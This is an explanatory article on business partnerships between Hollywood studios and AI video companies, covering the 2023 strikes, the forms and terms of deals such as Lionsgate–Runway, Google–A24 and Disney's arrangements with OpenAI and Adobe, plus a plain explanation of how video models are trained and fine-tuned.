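# Partnerships between Hollywood studios and AI companies

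## How films are made and where AI entered

Hollywood studios and artificial intelligence (AI) companies form partnerships to bring AI tools into the making of films and television series. Studios finance and distribute films and series, and the term now includes streaming companies such as Netflix as well as older companies such as Disney and Warner Bros. The AI companies mostly supply generative video models, which produce or alter moving images from text, pictures or existing footage. Some partners sign a contract to build or use a tool. In other cases, a studio buys an AI company, or one company takes an equity stake (part-ownership) in the other in exchange for cash or something else of value. The first public deal to build a model for a major studio dates from September 2024, a year after writers and actors went on strike partly over AI. Several larger deals followed between March and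 June 2026.

### From script to finished scene

LMU Pressbooks' *The Stages of Production* divides film-making into five stages, from development to distribution, while MasterClass counts three main phases: pre-production, production and post-production. The AI tools in the recent deals are mainly for those three phases.

A writer has written the argument and a producer has found the money, which typically takes years, according to Film Training Manitoba's *Stages of Production*. Pre-production, the planning before filming, usually takes three to eight weeks. The producers hire a crew and open an office, and a location scout finds a pier. A storyboard artist draws the scene shot by shot so that the director can see how the argument will look before anyone travels. On a bigger film, a team may also build a rough animated version, or pre-visualisation. Somebody also has to plan for weather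 that doesn't suit the scene. StudioBinder's *What is film production* explains that the usual precaution is a cover set, a second location in case the main one falls through.

According to Film Training Manitoba, filming typically takes four to ten weeks, though a half-hour television episode can take as few as four days. On the pier, the two actors repeat the argument while the director changes the camera's position. They are surrounded by camera operators, electricians, sound recordists, make-up artists and perhaps a few extras walking dogs. A small independent film has a crew of a couple of dozen people and a major blockbuster has thousands, according to MasterClass. Each day's raw footage is called the dailies. The term comes from the rush to process each day's film so that the crew could watch it, usually the next morning, and O'Reilly's *Dailies*, a chapter from a guide to post-production,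 notes that it still applies to tape, which needs no processing.

Post-production covers editing, effects and sound. The editor cuts the takes together and may find problems, such as a missing shot of the younger sister's face at the crucial line, or a sky that is bright in one shot and dark in the next. A colourist evens out the colours between shots. Visual effects artists make or change images by computer, for example to add the storm that didn't happen during filming. Combining these images with filmed footage into one picture is called compositing. Final-frame footage is what the audience sees, as opposed to the sketches and previews of the planning stage. The difference matters in judging claims about AI, because an error that is harmless in a storyboard can ruin a finished shot.

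Budgets sort these costs into two groups. Yamdu's *Production Phases* puts the lead actors, director, writer and producer above the line, where fees vary enormously with fame. Everything else is below the line, including the crew, sets, extras and effects. For the sisters' argument, that means the pier rental, the lighting, the dog walkers and the storm. AI companies have aimed many of their tools at this part of the budget. Netflix bought one such company, InterPositive, in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) noted that InterPositive's software speeds up relighting, compositing and continuity management (keeping details consistent from shot to shot), and that this work employs large numbers of visual effects professionals.

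### What a generative video model does

A generative video model produces video from a text description, an image or existing footage. For the pier scene, a user might type a sentence about storm clouds over a grey sea and receive a few seconds of video. The user might instead supply the real shot and ask for a darker sky, which should change only the background and leave the actors as they were. Products differ in how much of this they offer. *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal* (Meyer, 2024) described OpenAI's Sora as more of a straight text-to-video tool, whereas the start-up Runway also sold automated editing, effects and rotoscoping, the frame-by-frame tracing of filmed figures.

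Such a model contains a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts them on many examples until the model performs its task well. A model with general training may well produce a convincing pier, but it is much less likely to produce this particular pier, or the same red coat on the same sister in twelve consecutive shots. Engineers deal with this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of material. The obvious material for a studio to use is the dailies of the film in progress and its library, meaning all the films and series whose rights it holds. Lionsgate, the studio behind the John Wick and Hunger Games films, had more than 20,000 titles in its library when Runway (2024) announced a partnership with it.

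### The strikes of 2023

Film-makers were using AI well before studios began signing deals with AI companies. By the spring of 2023 they had used it to make actors look younger, to remove swear words from scenes in post-production and to recreate the voices of Anthony Bourdain and Andy Warhol after their deaths, as Coyle reported in *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike* (2023). ChatGPT, which could draft a scene on request, made AI a bigger concern for writers. It was less than six months old when the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike in the first week of May.

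The writers' main grievance was pay. In its bargaining summary of 1 May, the WGA (2023) valued its demands at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million. AI appears in one short entry near the end of the summary. The guild wanted to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI output as source material, and training AI on scripts covered by its contract. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

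A fear that Coyle described helps explain the demand about source material. A studio could get a rough draft from a chatbot with a prompt such as "a heist movie set in Beijing", then hire a writer at a lower rate to improve it. This could hurt writers' pay even if the drafts weren't good, and in 2023 they mostly weren't. Danny Strong, who created the series *Dopesick*, called ChatGPT "a terrible writer" but said this could change. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought the writers feared that the practice would be very hard to stop once it became normal. So the guild was bargaining over the tool before it worked well. The strike lasted 148 days, and Coyle (2023), writing again that September, judged that the writers had secured significant guardrails.

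The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had called its own strike on 13 July, and both unions were on strike together for the first time in more than 60 years. Pay was again a major issue. The actors wanted an 11% rise in the first year, and the studios offered 5%. AI affected actors more directly than writers because it could copy the actors themselves. The union demanded informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica, which is a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice.

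The two sides still disagree about what the studios had proposed in return. In *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day's work and use their likenesses for any purpose, forever. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said one day's pay in remarks printed in the union's magazine. The AMPTP called the claim false. According to its statement in Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*, the "current" proposal allowed a replica only in the film the actor was working on, and any other use required consent and a minimum payment. An earlier draft could have been harsher, since the AMPTP described only the "current" proposal, and neither side's statement included the proposal's text.

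SAG-AFTRA also accused the studios of wanting to train AI systems on actors' performances without consent or pay. The AMPTP did not address this accusation in its reply to Next TV. According to the union's magazine, actors feared large studios more than independent AI firms because a studio already holds the copyright in an actor's past performances and, with the right technology, could use them to make new ones. Studio libraries were therefore a point of conflict more than a year before Lionsgate announced that it would train a model on its own library.

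### From the first deal to the run of 2026

The early tools produced six-fingered hands and mouths that did not move properly, according to a July 2026 Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. These faults kept AI video out of close-ups of people but mattered far less in planning, where the first public studio deal began. On 18 September 2024, Lionsgate and Runway announced that Runway would build a model customised on the studio's catalogue. Meyer reported that Lionsgate meant to use it first for storyboards and later, once Runway had fine-tuned it sufficiently, for effects such as explosions. The companies did not publish the price. Artists were suing Runway over copyright at the time, and its chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, hoped that a deal with a willing studio would improve the reputation of AI in the arts.

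AFP judged in July 2026 that the image quality of recent AI-made advertisements and short films had crossed a threshold, even when they included human characters. Runway had gone further in May, calling the technology "good enough to become invisible" in many cases, provided the story was strong. But Runway sells the technology and AFP's examples were short, so neither statement shows that a model could produce a whole feature film.

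The larger deals began on 5 March 2026, when Netflix bought InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck had founded in 2022. The company had about a dozen employees and made a post-production tool that is not used to create new films from scratch, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). Netflix did not disclose the price that day, but AFP later reported it as $587 million. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Netflix's technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, said that innovation "should empower storytellers, not replace them". Nearly every later announcement has included a similar promise.

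On 16 April the production company Wonder Project and the AI company Luma launched Innovative Dreams, a business that films real actors and places them in AI-generated settings. Amazon's cloud computing arm backs the business, which will also work for outside studios, according to Luma (2026). On 11 June Runway (2026) announced that Lionsgate had taken an equity stake in Runway and that the two would develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes. On 22 June Google announced a research partnership with A24, an independent studio with a reputation for backing directors. Google said only that it "has made an investment"; Bonk (2026), in *A24 takes on Google money to build AI tools*, reported the sum as $75 million. In this deal the technology company put money into the studio, the reverse of the Netflix purchase.

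### Hollywood in July 2026

*A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, a 22 July AFP report carried by Digital Journal, described an industry that was signing more partnerships and using AI more openly. In 2025, Mike Mosallam, an executive at the production company Shadowbox Studios, had said that everybody was "still wrapping their head around it". By mid-July 2026, Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos was telling investors that about 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI, mostly in post-production.

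AFP reported that film companies also insisted the creative process would remain untouched. Jon Erwin, who runs Innovative Dreams, sees the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera as the core of film-making, and AI as a way to enlarge the sets and the scope. AFP likewise found Netflix using AI mainly at the edges of production, from early concept pictures to colour grading. The companies' claim fits the tools they have described, but it offers little comfort to set builders and compositors, whose work falls outside the core as Erwin defines it.

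AFP reported that technicians, actors and camera operators still had a place in filmmaking, but that nobody could say how many of them productions would need. The actor Matt Damon was more pessimistic. He stars in *The Odyssey*, which was shot across three continents, and he doubted that studios would pay for films made that way for much longer.

The AFP report added that five older studios, Paramount, Universal, Sony, Walt Disney and Warner Bros, had "officially stayed on the sidelines". But Palmeri (2026), who wrote Bloomberg's story on the InterPositive purchase, had already noted in March that Disney and Paramount were adopting AI. Disney had also agreed to a billion-dollar AI investment, but that deal was off by the time FutureParty published *Lionsgate Takes Stake In Runway AI* in June. That same month, Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) reported that Disney's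 theme-park designers were working with custom models from the software company Adobe, trained on characters from *Frozen*, *Moana* and other films. AFP's remark is therefore most accurate for public deals about making films, and for Disney it was accurate only until 9 November 2026, when Disney and Adobe announced a multi-year partnership on generative models tailored to the studio's properties. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, described the partnership as a step towards production-ready images and more creative projects.

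## The kinds of deal and what each side gets

Companies have used the word "partnership" for arrangements that have little in common. Netflix bought an AI company, Google bought part of a studio, and Disney agreed to let the public make videos with Mickey Mouse. The deals take seven basic forms, and some combine two or three. In the long run, the price probably matters less than who owns the resulting model and whether the AI company may train its own products on the studio's films. Press coverage tends to concentrate on the price, and companies often leave ownership out of their announcements.

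### Seven forms of deal

In an outright purchase, the studio pays cash and gets the software, the engineers who wrote it and the right to keep both from competitors. The main example is Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, which gave Netflix exclusive post-production tools, according to The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24 as DeepMind launches AI filmmaking research* (2026). The studio also takes on the risk that the software becomes outdated or the engineers leave. AI tools age quickly, and a company that has spent $587 million on one will find it harder to switch than one that rents.

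A studio can get a stake in an AI company by giving it something other than cash, such as characters, footage or a famous name to show to other customers. Lionsgate may have got its stake in Runway this way, but IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, described the stake only as "undisclosed". *AI in Hollywood* (2026), a survey of the studios by the fan site Netflix Junkie, reports that Fox Entertainment took a stake in 2025 in Holywater, which makes short vertical dramas for phones, and committed to producing more than 200 titles for Holywater's apps over two years. In such deals the AI company normally keeps its model. The studio's shares are in the whole company, so they can lose value for reasons unrelated to film.

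A technology company can also invest in a studio, as Google did with A24. It can spend less by backing a single film, as OpenAI is doing with *Critterz*, an animated feature with a budget under $30 million.

In a joint venture, the partners set up a third business together. Wonder Project and Luma set up Innovative Dreams, with Wonder Project bringing film-makers and Luma bringing models. Each partner keeps its main business separate, which limits its losses. The partners have to settle in the venture's contract who owns any process they develop together, and a vague contract could cause trouble if one of them wants to leave.

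A software company can also build a custom model for one studio, as Adobe is doing for Disney. The studio supplies pictures and footage, and the software company supplies engineers and an existing model to fine-tune. The studio would expect that its competitors can't use its version. But if the software company owns the underlying model, a studio that ends the contract may lose the use of the version it helped make.

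Under a training licence, the AI company pays to train its own general model on the studio's films. It owns the resulting model and can sell it to anyone, including other studios. This deal is the hardest to reverse because, even if the studio declines to renew the licence, engineers cannot easily remove its films from the model without retraining it. A character licence is narrower, because it lets users generate particular characters and need not allow any training.

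Finally, a studio can build its own tools. Netflix has set up INKubator, an internal animation studio designed around AI, with its own producers and engineers. Netflix keeps its footage in-house and owns whatever the engineers make. But a studio that does this pays every salary and computing bill itself, and its tools may fall behind those of companies that spend far more on research.

| Form | Example | What the studio gets | What the AI company gets | Who owns the model | How it can fail |
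|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | Netflix and InterPositive | Software, engineers, exclusivity | Cash | Studio | The tool ages or the engineers leave |
| Stake without cash | Possibly Lionsgate and Runway | Shares | Material, productions, credibility | AI company | The shares lose value |
| Investment in a studio | Google and A24 | Cash, access to researchers | Shares, advice from film-makers | Not stated for new tools | Directors refuse the tools |
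| Joint venture | Wonder Project and Luma | A share of a new business | A share of a new business | Depends on the contract | The partners fall out |
| Custom model | Disney and Adobe | A model of its own characters and styles | Material, publicity, perhaps fees | Not stated | The contract ends and the model goes with it |
| Training licence | Google's talks with studios | A fee | Films to train on | AI company | Competitors benefit from the studio's films |
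| In-house tools | Netflix's INKubator | Control | Nothing, or fees for a base model | Studio, for what it builds | The tools fall behind |

### Google and A24

Google's $75 million investment in A24 was tied to their AI partnership and was not part of a wider A24 fundraising effort, according to *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026). It was Google's first stake in a film studio. The price was in line with the valuation in A24's earlier funding rounds, according to *Google and A24 Form $75 Million Partnership to Develop AI Filmmaking Tools* (mxdwn Movies, 2026). Google therefore seems to have paid roughly what other investors paid, without a large excess that would have looked like a fee for something else, such as films.

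Google's nonexclusive agreement with A24 runs for several years and lets A24 use other companies' tools. A24's engineers and filmmakers can work directly with the research and computing infrastructure of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind gets the reactions of working directors while it is still building its tools, but Google gets no access to A24's library or data. One early project, at A24 Labs, the studio's technology division, uses AI to generate storyboards.

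In The Week's *Google* (2026), a press round-up, the *IndieWire* journalist Brian Welk reassured film lovers that this was not an "IP deal nor a data-training deal". The published terms support him, but Google still gets valuable advice. Although a model can learn what a storyboard looks like from any large collection of them, only a director can explain why a particular one would not work on set. Google did not say who would own the resulting tools. It said that the goals, technical outputs and creative milestones would "evolve over time", which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the partnership has succeeded.

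Scott Belsky, the A24 partner who runs the technology division, told the *Wall Street Journal* that most AI developers wrongly promise cheaper and faster films when they should promise better ones. He presented this as what set the A24 deal apart, but Runway's Cristóbal Valenzuela said much the same about Lionsgate that month, praising the studio for treating AI as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". The ban on using the library is a firmer difference because it is a contract term.

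The deal's most obvious weakness is that A24 built its reputation on directors, some of whom dislike AI. According to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, Kane Parsons, who directed *Backrooms*, one of the studio's biggest recent hits, said he would make AI disappear with a snap of his fingers if he could. A24 can offer directors a storyboard tool, but it would risk its reputation by insisting that they use it. Google's investment isn't large enough to force A24 to insist. It wouldn't cover the cost of the studio's planned adaptation of the video game *Elden Ring*, which will reportedly be well over $100 million.

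### Disney, OpenAI and Sora

Disney's agreement with OpenAI combined a character licence with an investment, and it followed a public quarrel. OpenAI launched an app for its video generator Sora in September 2025, and users soon filled it with characters they had no permission to use. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) described a video of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, complained that videos infringing its members' work had "proliferated" on the service.

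On 11 December 2025 Disney announced that it would become Sora's first major content licensing partner. For three years, users would be able to put more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars into short videos. According to a summary by the radio station 92.9 The Wave, the agreement excluded actors' faces and voices and barred OpenAI from training its models on Disney content. A user could have asked for Iron Man in his helmet, but not for the actor's face. Tubefilter (2025) reported that Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, had already talked about letting Disney+ subscribers make short videos and watch other people's.

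Within the same 24 hours, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of copyright infringement on a "massive scale". The two moves were consistent, because a company has little reason to pay for Disney's characters if its competitors can use them for free.

Disney said that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, an unusual step for a company licensing out its characters, and receive warrants for more shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it becomes valuable only if the shares rise above that price. The deal involved no cash licensing fee and was entirely in warrants, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Taken together, the two accounts probably mean that Disney would buy $1 billion of shares and OpenAI would pay for the characters in warrants. Much of Disney's return would therefore have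 depended on OpenAI's share price. Disney also planned to become a major customer, using OpenAI's models in new products for Disney+ and giving its employees ChatGPT.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the transaction had never closed and that no money had changed hands, according to Disney Tourist Blog, a fan site that relayed the report. The news article *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* cited a similar account from Axios. It also quoted OpenAI's December description of the agreement as "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" and to board approvals. The companies had expected the first videos in early 2026, but 404 Media noted that Disney never let people make any.

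OpenAI said publicly that it wanted to simplify its range of products. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported that Sora's use of computing power left less for other teams at OpenAI, and the *Financial Times* reported that the deal never got started because OpenAI's strategy had changed. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*, pointed to Sora's limited commercial promise and OpenAI's growing focus on productivity tools. In all of these accounts the decision was OpenAI's, and none cites copyright or the unions as a cause.

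Some headlines nevertheless reported that Disney had cancelled the deal or pulled out of it. This is probably true only in the sense that Disney had no reason to go ahead once the product was closing, and the closure reportedly surprised the company. Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) took Disney's response to mean that it would look for other AI platforms. Disney had negotiated careful limits on what OpenAI could do with its characters, but these did not protect it when OpenAI lost interest in video.

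### Disney and Adobe

Less than eight months later, Disney announced its alliance with Adobe, whose Photoshop and Premiere are standard tools for editing pictures and video. The alliance's main AI product is Firefly Foundry, Adobe's service for building custom models. The models for Disney learn the attributes of its characters, settings and visual styles, and Adobe (2026) promised that they would produce "commercially safe and production-ready outputs". Disney also gets early access to new Adobe products and help from dedicated engineers and researchers.

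Disney's theme-park designers already use Adobe's models, including one that turns a hand-drawn sketch into finished concept art and another that produces pictures in the style of a particular franchise. Use in films is at an earlier stage. Adobe's summary describes the work as "concept exploration" in Disney's innovation labs and development work for its parks and cruises. One of those labs, The Walt Disney Studios' StudioLAB, will test ways to use Adobe's technology in the studios' work. Adobe did not name a film or series that would use the models, so "production-ready" is best read as a goal.

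Adobe gets a lot of publicity. It can call itself an "Official AI Innovation Partner" of Disney, it will have a larger presence across Disney's media platforms, and it will run marketing campaigns with the parks, the cruise line and ESPN, Disney's sports network. The Disney executive quoted in the announcement, Becca Vodnoy, runs corporate alliances, not film production. The companies gave no price, and it isn't clear who is paying whom. Disney may be buying software, Adobe may be paying for the association as a sponsor would, or both.

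Ownership is just as unclear, since Adobe calls the models "proprietary" without saying who owns them. If Disney owns them and can run them without Adobe's service, it will have a lasting asset. Otherwise, it will again depend on a supplier, although Adobe has supplied it for decades and the users will be Disney's own staff, whereas the Sora plan would have let the public use the characters.

### Google's offers to the studios

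While A24 kept its library closed, Google quietly approached larger studios, including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, about licences to train its models on theirs, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported in *谷歌游说好莱坞授权IP用AI 影视产业合作新增长点* on 31 August 2026. Industry insiders told the site that Google's AI could not serve large productions well unless Google adapted it using Hollywood footage and the data describing that footage.

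The talks also covered how studios would use Google's tools in production and whether they would license characters for AI-made videos. Google could share advertising income from YouTube. The character licence would resemble the one Disney gave OpenAI, with the advantage that YouTube already has a huge audience and a working system for paying rights holders.

By the end of August no studio had agreed. CFi.CN attributed this mainly to the legal complications of copyright and likely resistance from the actors' and writers' unions. Price could be another obstacle. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, speculated that Google's approach could be worth millions of dollars per character, or perhaps billions for wider access to films. In publishing, News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in May 2024 to let OpenAI use its articles in a deal that could be worth more than $250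 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. At that rate, a studio that let Google learn from its whole library would receive about half the cost of one ordinary wide-release film each year, which MediaPost put at nearly $100 million.

*Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, describes earlier offers to studios by Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Studios were wary of handing over films without control over how the technology companies would use them. Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programmes from specific divisions. Disney and Netflix refused to license content but were interested in other kinds of collaboration.

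Disney has been fairly consistent since then. It barred OpenAI from training on its content, and the models Adobe is training on its characters are for Disney's own use. A licence for Google's general models would be a real change of policy, and Disney had accused Google of mass infringement nine months before the talks became public. Disney might still agree, since a licence could both settle that dispute and bring in money.

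### Start-ups and technology giants

Hollywood's AI partners include start-ups, such as InterPositive, Runway and Luma, and established companies, such as Google and Adobe. OpenAI is young, but "start-up" hardly describes a company in which Amazon alone has a $50 billion investment. The AFP report carried by The Standard, which said Hollywood was "striking up partnerships with AI start-ups", therefore describes only some of the partners.

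A studio can ask for more from a start-up than from a technology giant. A well-known studio is a valuable customer for a start-up, so it may be able to get shares or exclusive rights, or buy the whole company. A giant doesn't need the studio's business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, and its investment in A24 equals about 0.04% of that. If Google's priorities change, A24 will have little influence over what Google does, just as Disney had little influence over the closure of Sora.

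Start-ups carry a different risk. They can run out of money, or a competitor can buy them. Other studios lost the chance to use InterPositive's tools when Netflix bought the company.

A tech giant's investments can also affect which films reach an audience. In June 2026, days before the A24 announcement, Amazon dropped a nearly finished film about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly because it showed OpenAI in a bad light. The Next Web cited the case as a warning to A24, which may one day want to make a film that displeases Google. Google's stake is small and no one has reported any such pressure, but a studio that only rented Google's software would not run this risk.

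### The older studios and Amazon

Disney is the clearest exception to AFP's remark that the five older studios had stayed on the sidelines. It was willing to take part, but OpenAI ended the plan.

There is less evidence on Warner Bros., Universal and Paramount, and most of it concerns work outside film-making. According to Netflix Junkie, Warner Bros. Discovery used Google's cloud service in 2024 to caption unscripted programmes, which cut the time needed by nearly 80% and the cost by about half. Netflix Junkie also listed a 2024 partnership between Paramount's advertising division and Waymark, whose software makes television advertisements for local businesses. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reported that Peacock, the streaming service of Universal's parent company, had introduced an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen. AFP's description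 still holds for Warner, Universal and Paramount if it refers only to announced partnerships for making films.

The studios' announced deals may not cover all their use of AI. Disney, Universal and Warner are suing the image generator Midjourney over copyright, and a magistrate judge in the case ordered all three to hand over some data on their own use of AI. The judge refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Sony's use of AI is less clear. Sony is not among the studios named in CFi.CN's report on Google's approaches, but this is weak evidence, since a studio can use AI every day without a public partner.

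Two of the five may soon have the same owner. Paramount plans to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion, though it has paused the closing while the Writers Guild and several Democratic state attorneys general fight the merger in court, according to Law360's *AGs, WGA Slam Paramount's Bid For $1.9B Merger Suit Bond*. Paramount wants to release 30 cinema films a year if the purchase goes through, and MediaPost suggested licence fees from Google could help pay for them. The merged company would also control two of the libraries an AI company might want, which would strengthen its position in negotiations.

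Amazon has been much more open. It owns both a studio and one of the largest cloud computing businesses, so it can supply many of its own tools. In May 2026 the two businesses launched a fund for creators who use generative AI at AI on the Lot, a conference at Amazon's studio in Culver City. TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* reported that Hollywood executives had once sat silently in the conference's audience, taking notes, and that three years later Amazon's executives were on stage explaining how they used the technology. The fund's first projects are three animated series for Prime Video, including *Punky Duck*, from the film-maker Jorge R. Gutierrez. Because they are animated, none requires a model to produce a convincing human face.

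## Lionsgate and Runway: training a model on a studio's library

Lionsgate's agreement with Runway in September 2024 was the first public attempt to train an AI model on a studio's film library to help make new films. A year later, people familiar with the project said the library was too small. Whether they were right depends on how Runway used the films, because training a video model from scratch takes far more footage than adapting an existing one. Much of the debate about the deal has confused these two approaches.

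### How a video model learns

Training starts with a very large number of short clips, each with a written description. Suppose one shows the two sisters arguing on the pier for five seconds. At 24 frames a second and 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the clip is about 332 million numbers. That is too many to work on directly, so a separate program called an autoencoder compresses the clip first. A common design shrinks the clip eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time, and keeps 16 values at each remaining point. This leaves about 6.9 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original. Engineers call the compressed clip a latent, and the second half of the autoencoder can turn it back into pictures with little visible loss.

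The training program then adds random noise to the latent. Sometimes it adds a little, and the pier would still be recognisable. Sometimes it adds so much that almost nothing of the scene is left. The model receives the noisy latent, the description and the noise level, and it has to estimate the noise. The program knows the right answer because it added the noise itself. It measures the error, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next clip. In symbols, the noisy latent is

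zₜ = aₜz₀ + bₜε

and the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, called the loss, is

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² ]

- z₀ is the latent of the clean clip.
- ε is the noise, a random number for every number in the latent.
- t is the noise level, and aₜ and bₜ are fixed weights that set how much of the clip and how much noise go into the mixture zₜ.
- c is the written description, converted into numbers.
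- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model.
- ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise.
- ‖…‖² means squaring the error at every point and adding up the results.
- E means taking the average over all the clips, noise levels and random draws.

If a single clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, and their respective weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the mixture is 0.48 − 0.40, or 0.08. If the model estimates the noise at −0.3, it is off by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04.

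Estimating noise teaches a model what pictures usually look like, because it can't separate the noise from the picture otherwise. It learns, for example, that a horizon stays level and a red coat stays red from one frame to the next. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and a description. The model removes a little of the noise at a time, often over dozens of steps, and the autoencoder expands the result into frames. Each attempt starts from different noise, so the same request gives a different video every time. Many newer models estimate the direction from noise to clean video instead of the noise itself, but they are trained in much the same way.

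### Fine-tuning and the low-rank shortcut

Fine-tuning starts with the numbers of a working model and continues this procedure with the same formula but fewer clips. The model has already learned how water moves and how coats hang, so it only has to learn the particular water and coat in the new clips.

Adjusting every number in a large model is expensive, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. Most of a model's numbers sit in large tables, or weight matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. The engineers freeze this matrix, W, and train two thin ones. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so there are 131,072 to train instead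 of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Multiplying B by A produces a full-sized table of corrections, which the model adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

The 16 is called the rank. It limits the corrections to combinations of 16 basic patterns, which is often enough to push a general model towards one character or visual style. Hobbyists train these adapters on a few dozen pictures or clips.

An adapter is small enough to store separately, so a supplier can keep one general model and attach a different adapter for each customer. But an adapter doesn't work without the model it was trained for.

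Runway has not disclosed which method it used for Lionsgate. Its 2024 announcement described the "creation and training of a new AI model" customised on the studio's catalogue, wording that fits several methods. *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, described the plan as fine-tuning Runway's own models on Lionsgate productions. This is by far the most likely reading, because Runway already had a working model and would have had little reason to discard that training and start again.

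### What the two companies agreed in 2024

The agreement seems to have been largely an exchange. Lionsgate gave Runway access to its library and was to get a custom model in return, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024). A Lionsgate executive told the *Journal* that the model could save the studio "millions and millions of dollars". Runway gained a famous customer and professionally made footage that it had the owner's consent to use. That consent was valuable because 404 Media had accused Runway, two months earlier, of training on YouTube videos without permission.

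Published accounts differ on how exclusive the model would be. Business Wire's *Runway Partners with Lionsgate in First-of-its-Kind AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the model as "exclusively designed" to help Lionsgate and its film-makers. The text on Runway's website uses "fundamentally designed" instead. Runway also wrote there that it was considering ways to offer "these models as templates" to individual creators who wanted to train their own. Runway's Cristóbal Valenzuela told Meyer that various options were open, including letting other studios use the model, which he compared to renting out a physical studio.

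Renting out a model differs from renting out a sound stage because a model fine-tuned on John Wick would carry some of that film's look into anything a competitor made with it. Lionsgate would presumably have wanted a veto over such rentals or a share of the income. Neither company has said whether Lionsgate had either.

### An anime in three hours

Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chairman, became the deal's most enthusiastic promoter. He described his plans to Shapiro (2025) in *EVERYONE IS ALREADY USING AI (AND HIDING IT)*, a *New York* magazine feature. In the passages that Longreads excerpted, Burns had just asked Valenzuela to generate a trailer for a film that nobody had shot. Lionsgate would take the trailer to a festival and use AI scenes based on the script to sell the film in advance. The film might cost only $10 million but would look closer to a $100 million one.

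Burns also wanted to repackage films Lionsgate already owned. His example was one of the studio's big action franchises, which TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* took to be John Wick. He said he would ask for a PG-13 anime version to reach a younger audience, and "three hours later, I'll have the movie". He added that he would have to pay the actors and everyone else with rights in the film.

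The trailer was the more realistic idea, because a trailer lasts only a couple of minutes and isn't expected to explain the plot. But the anime remake was less far-fetched than it sounds, because the software would work from an existing film. By September 2024, Runway's Gen-3 Alpha model could already redraw video in a new style while following its shapes and movements, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. The model would draw Keanu Reeves as a cartoon, crossing the room and firing the gun as he did in the original.

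Computing would have been cheap too. Runway charged software developers between $0.60 and $1.20 for up to five seconds of video. At those prices, generating a 100-minute film as 1,200 five-second clips would have cost between $720 and $1,440. Generating every clip 20 times would have cost less than $30,000.

The three-hour figure is much harder to defend. Watching the finished film once takes 100 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes for everything else. If an editor compared just two versions of each piece, viewing them would take 200 minutes. Somebody would also have to check that the hero had the same face in all 1,200 pieces, and a PG-13 version of a violent film needs new cuts as well as new drawings. With enough computers, a rough version might have been possible in three hours, but not a film that Lionsgate could sell, at least with the tools of 2025. Gizmodo's *Lionsgate Is Finding Out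 It’s Really Hard to Make Movies With AI* noted later that year that the remake had not happened.

### Was the library too small?

TheWrap reported in September 2025 that the partnership had run into problems. Two people familiar with it said a single custom model built on Lionsgate's catalogue couldn't support projects as large as the ones Burns had described. One of them said the catalogue was "too small to create a model", and that even Disney's was too small. TheWrap also reported legal doubts about actors' rights in old films. Runway did not respond to its request for comment.

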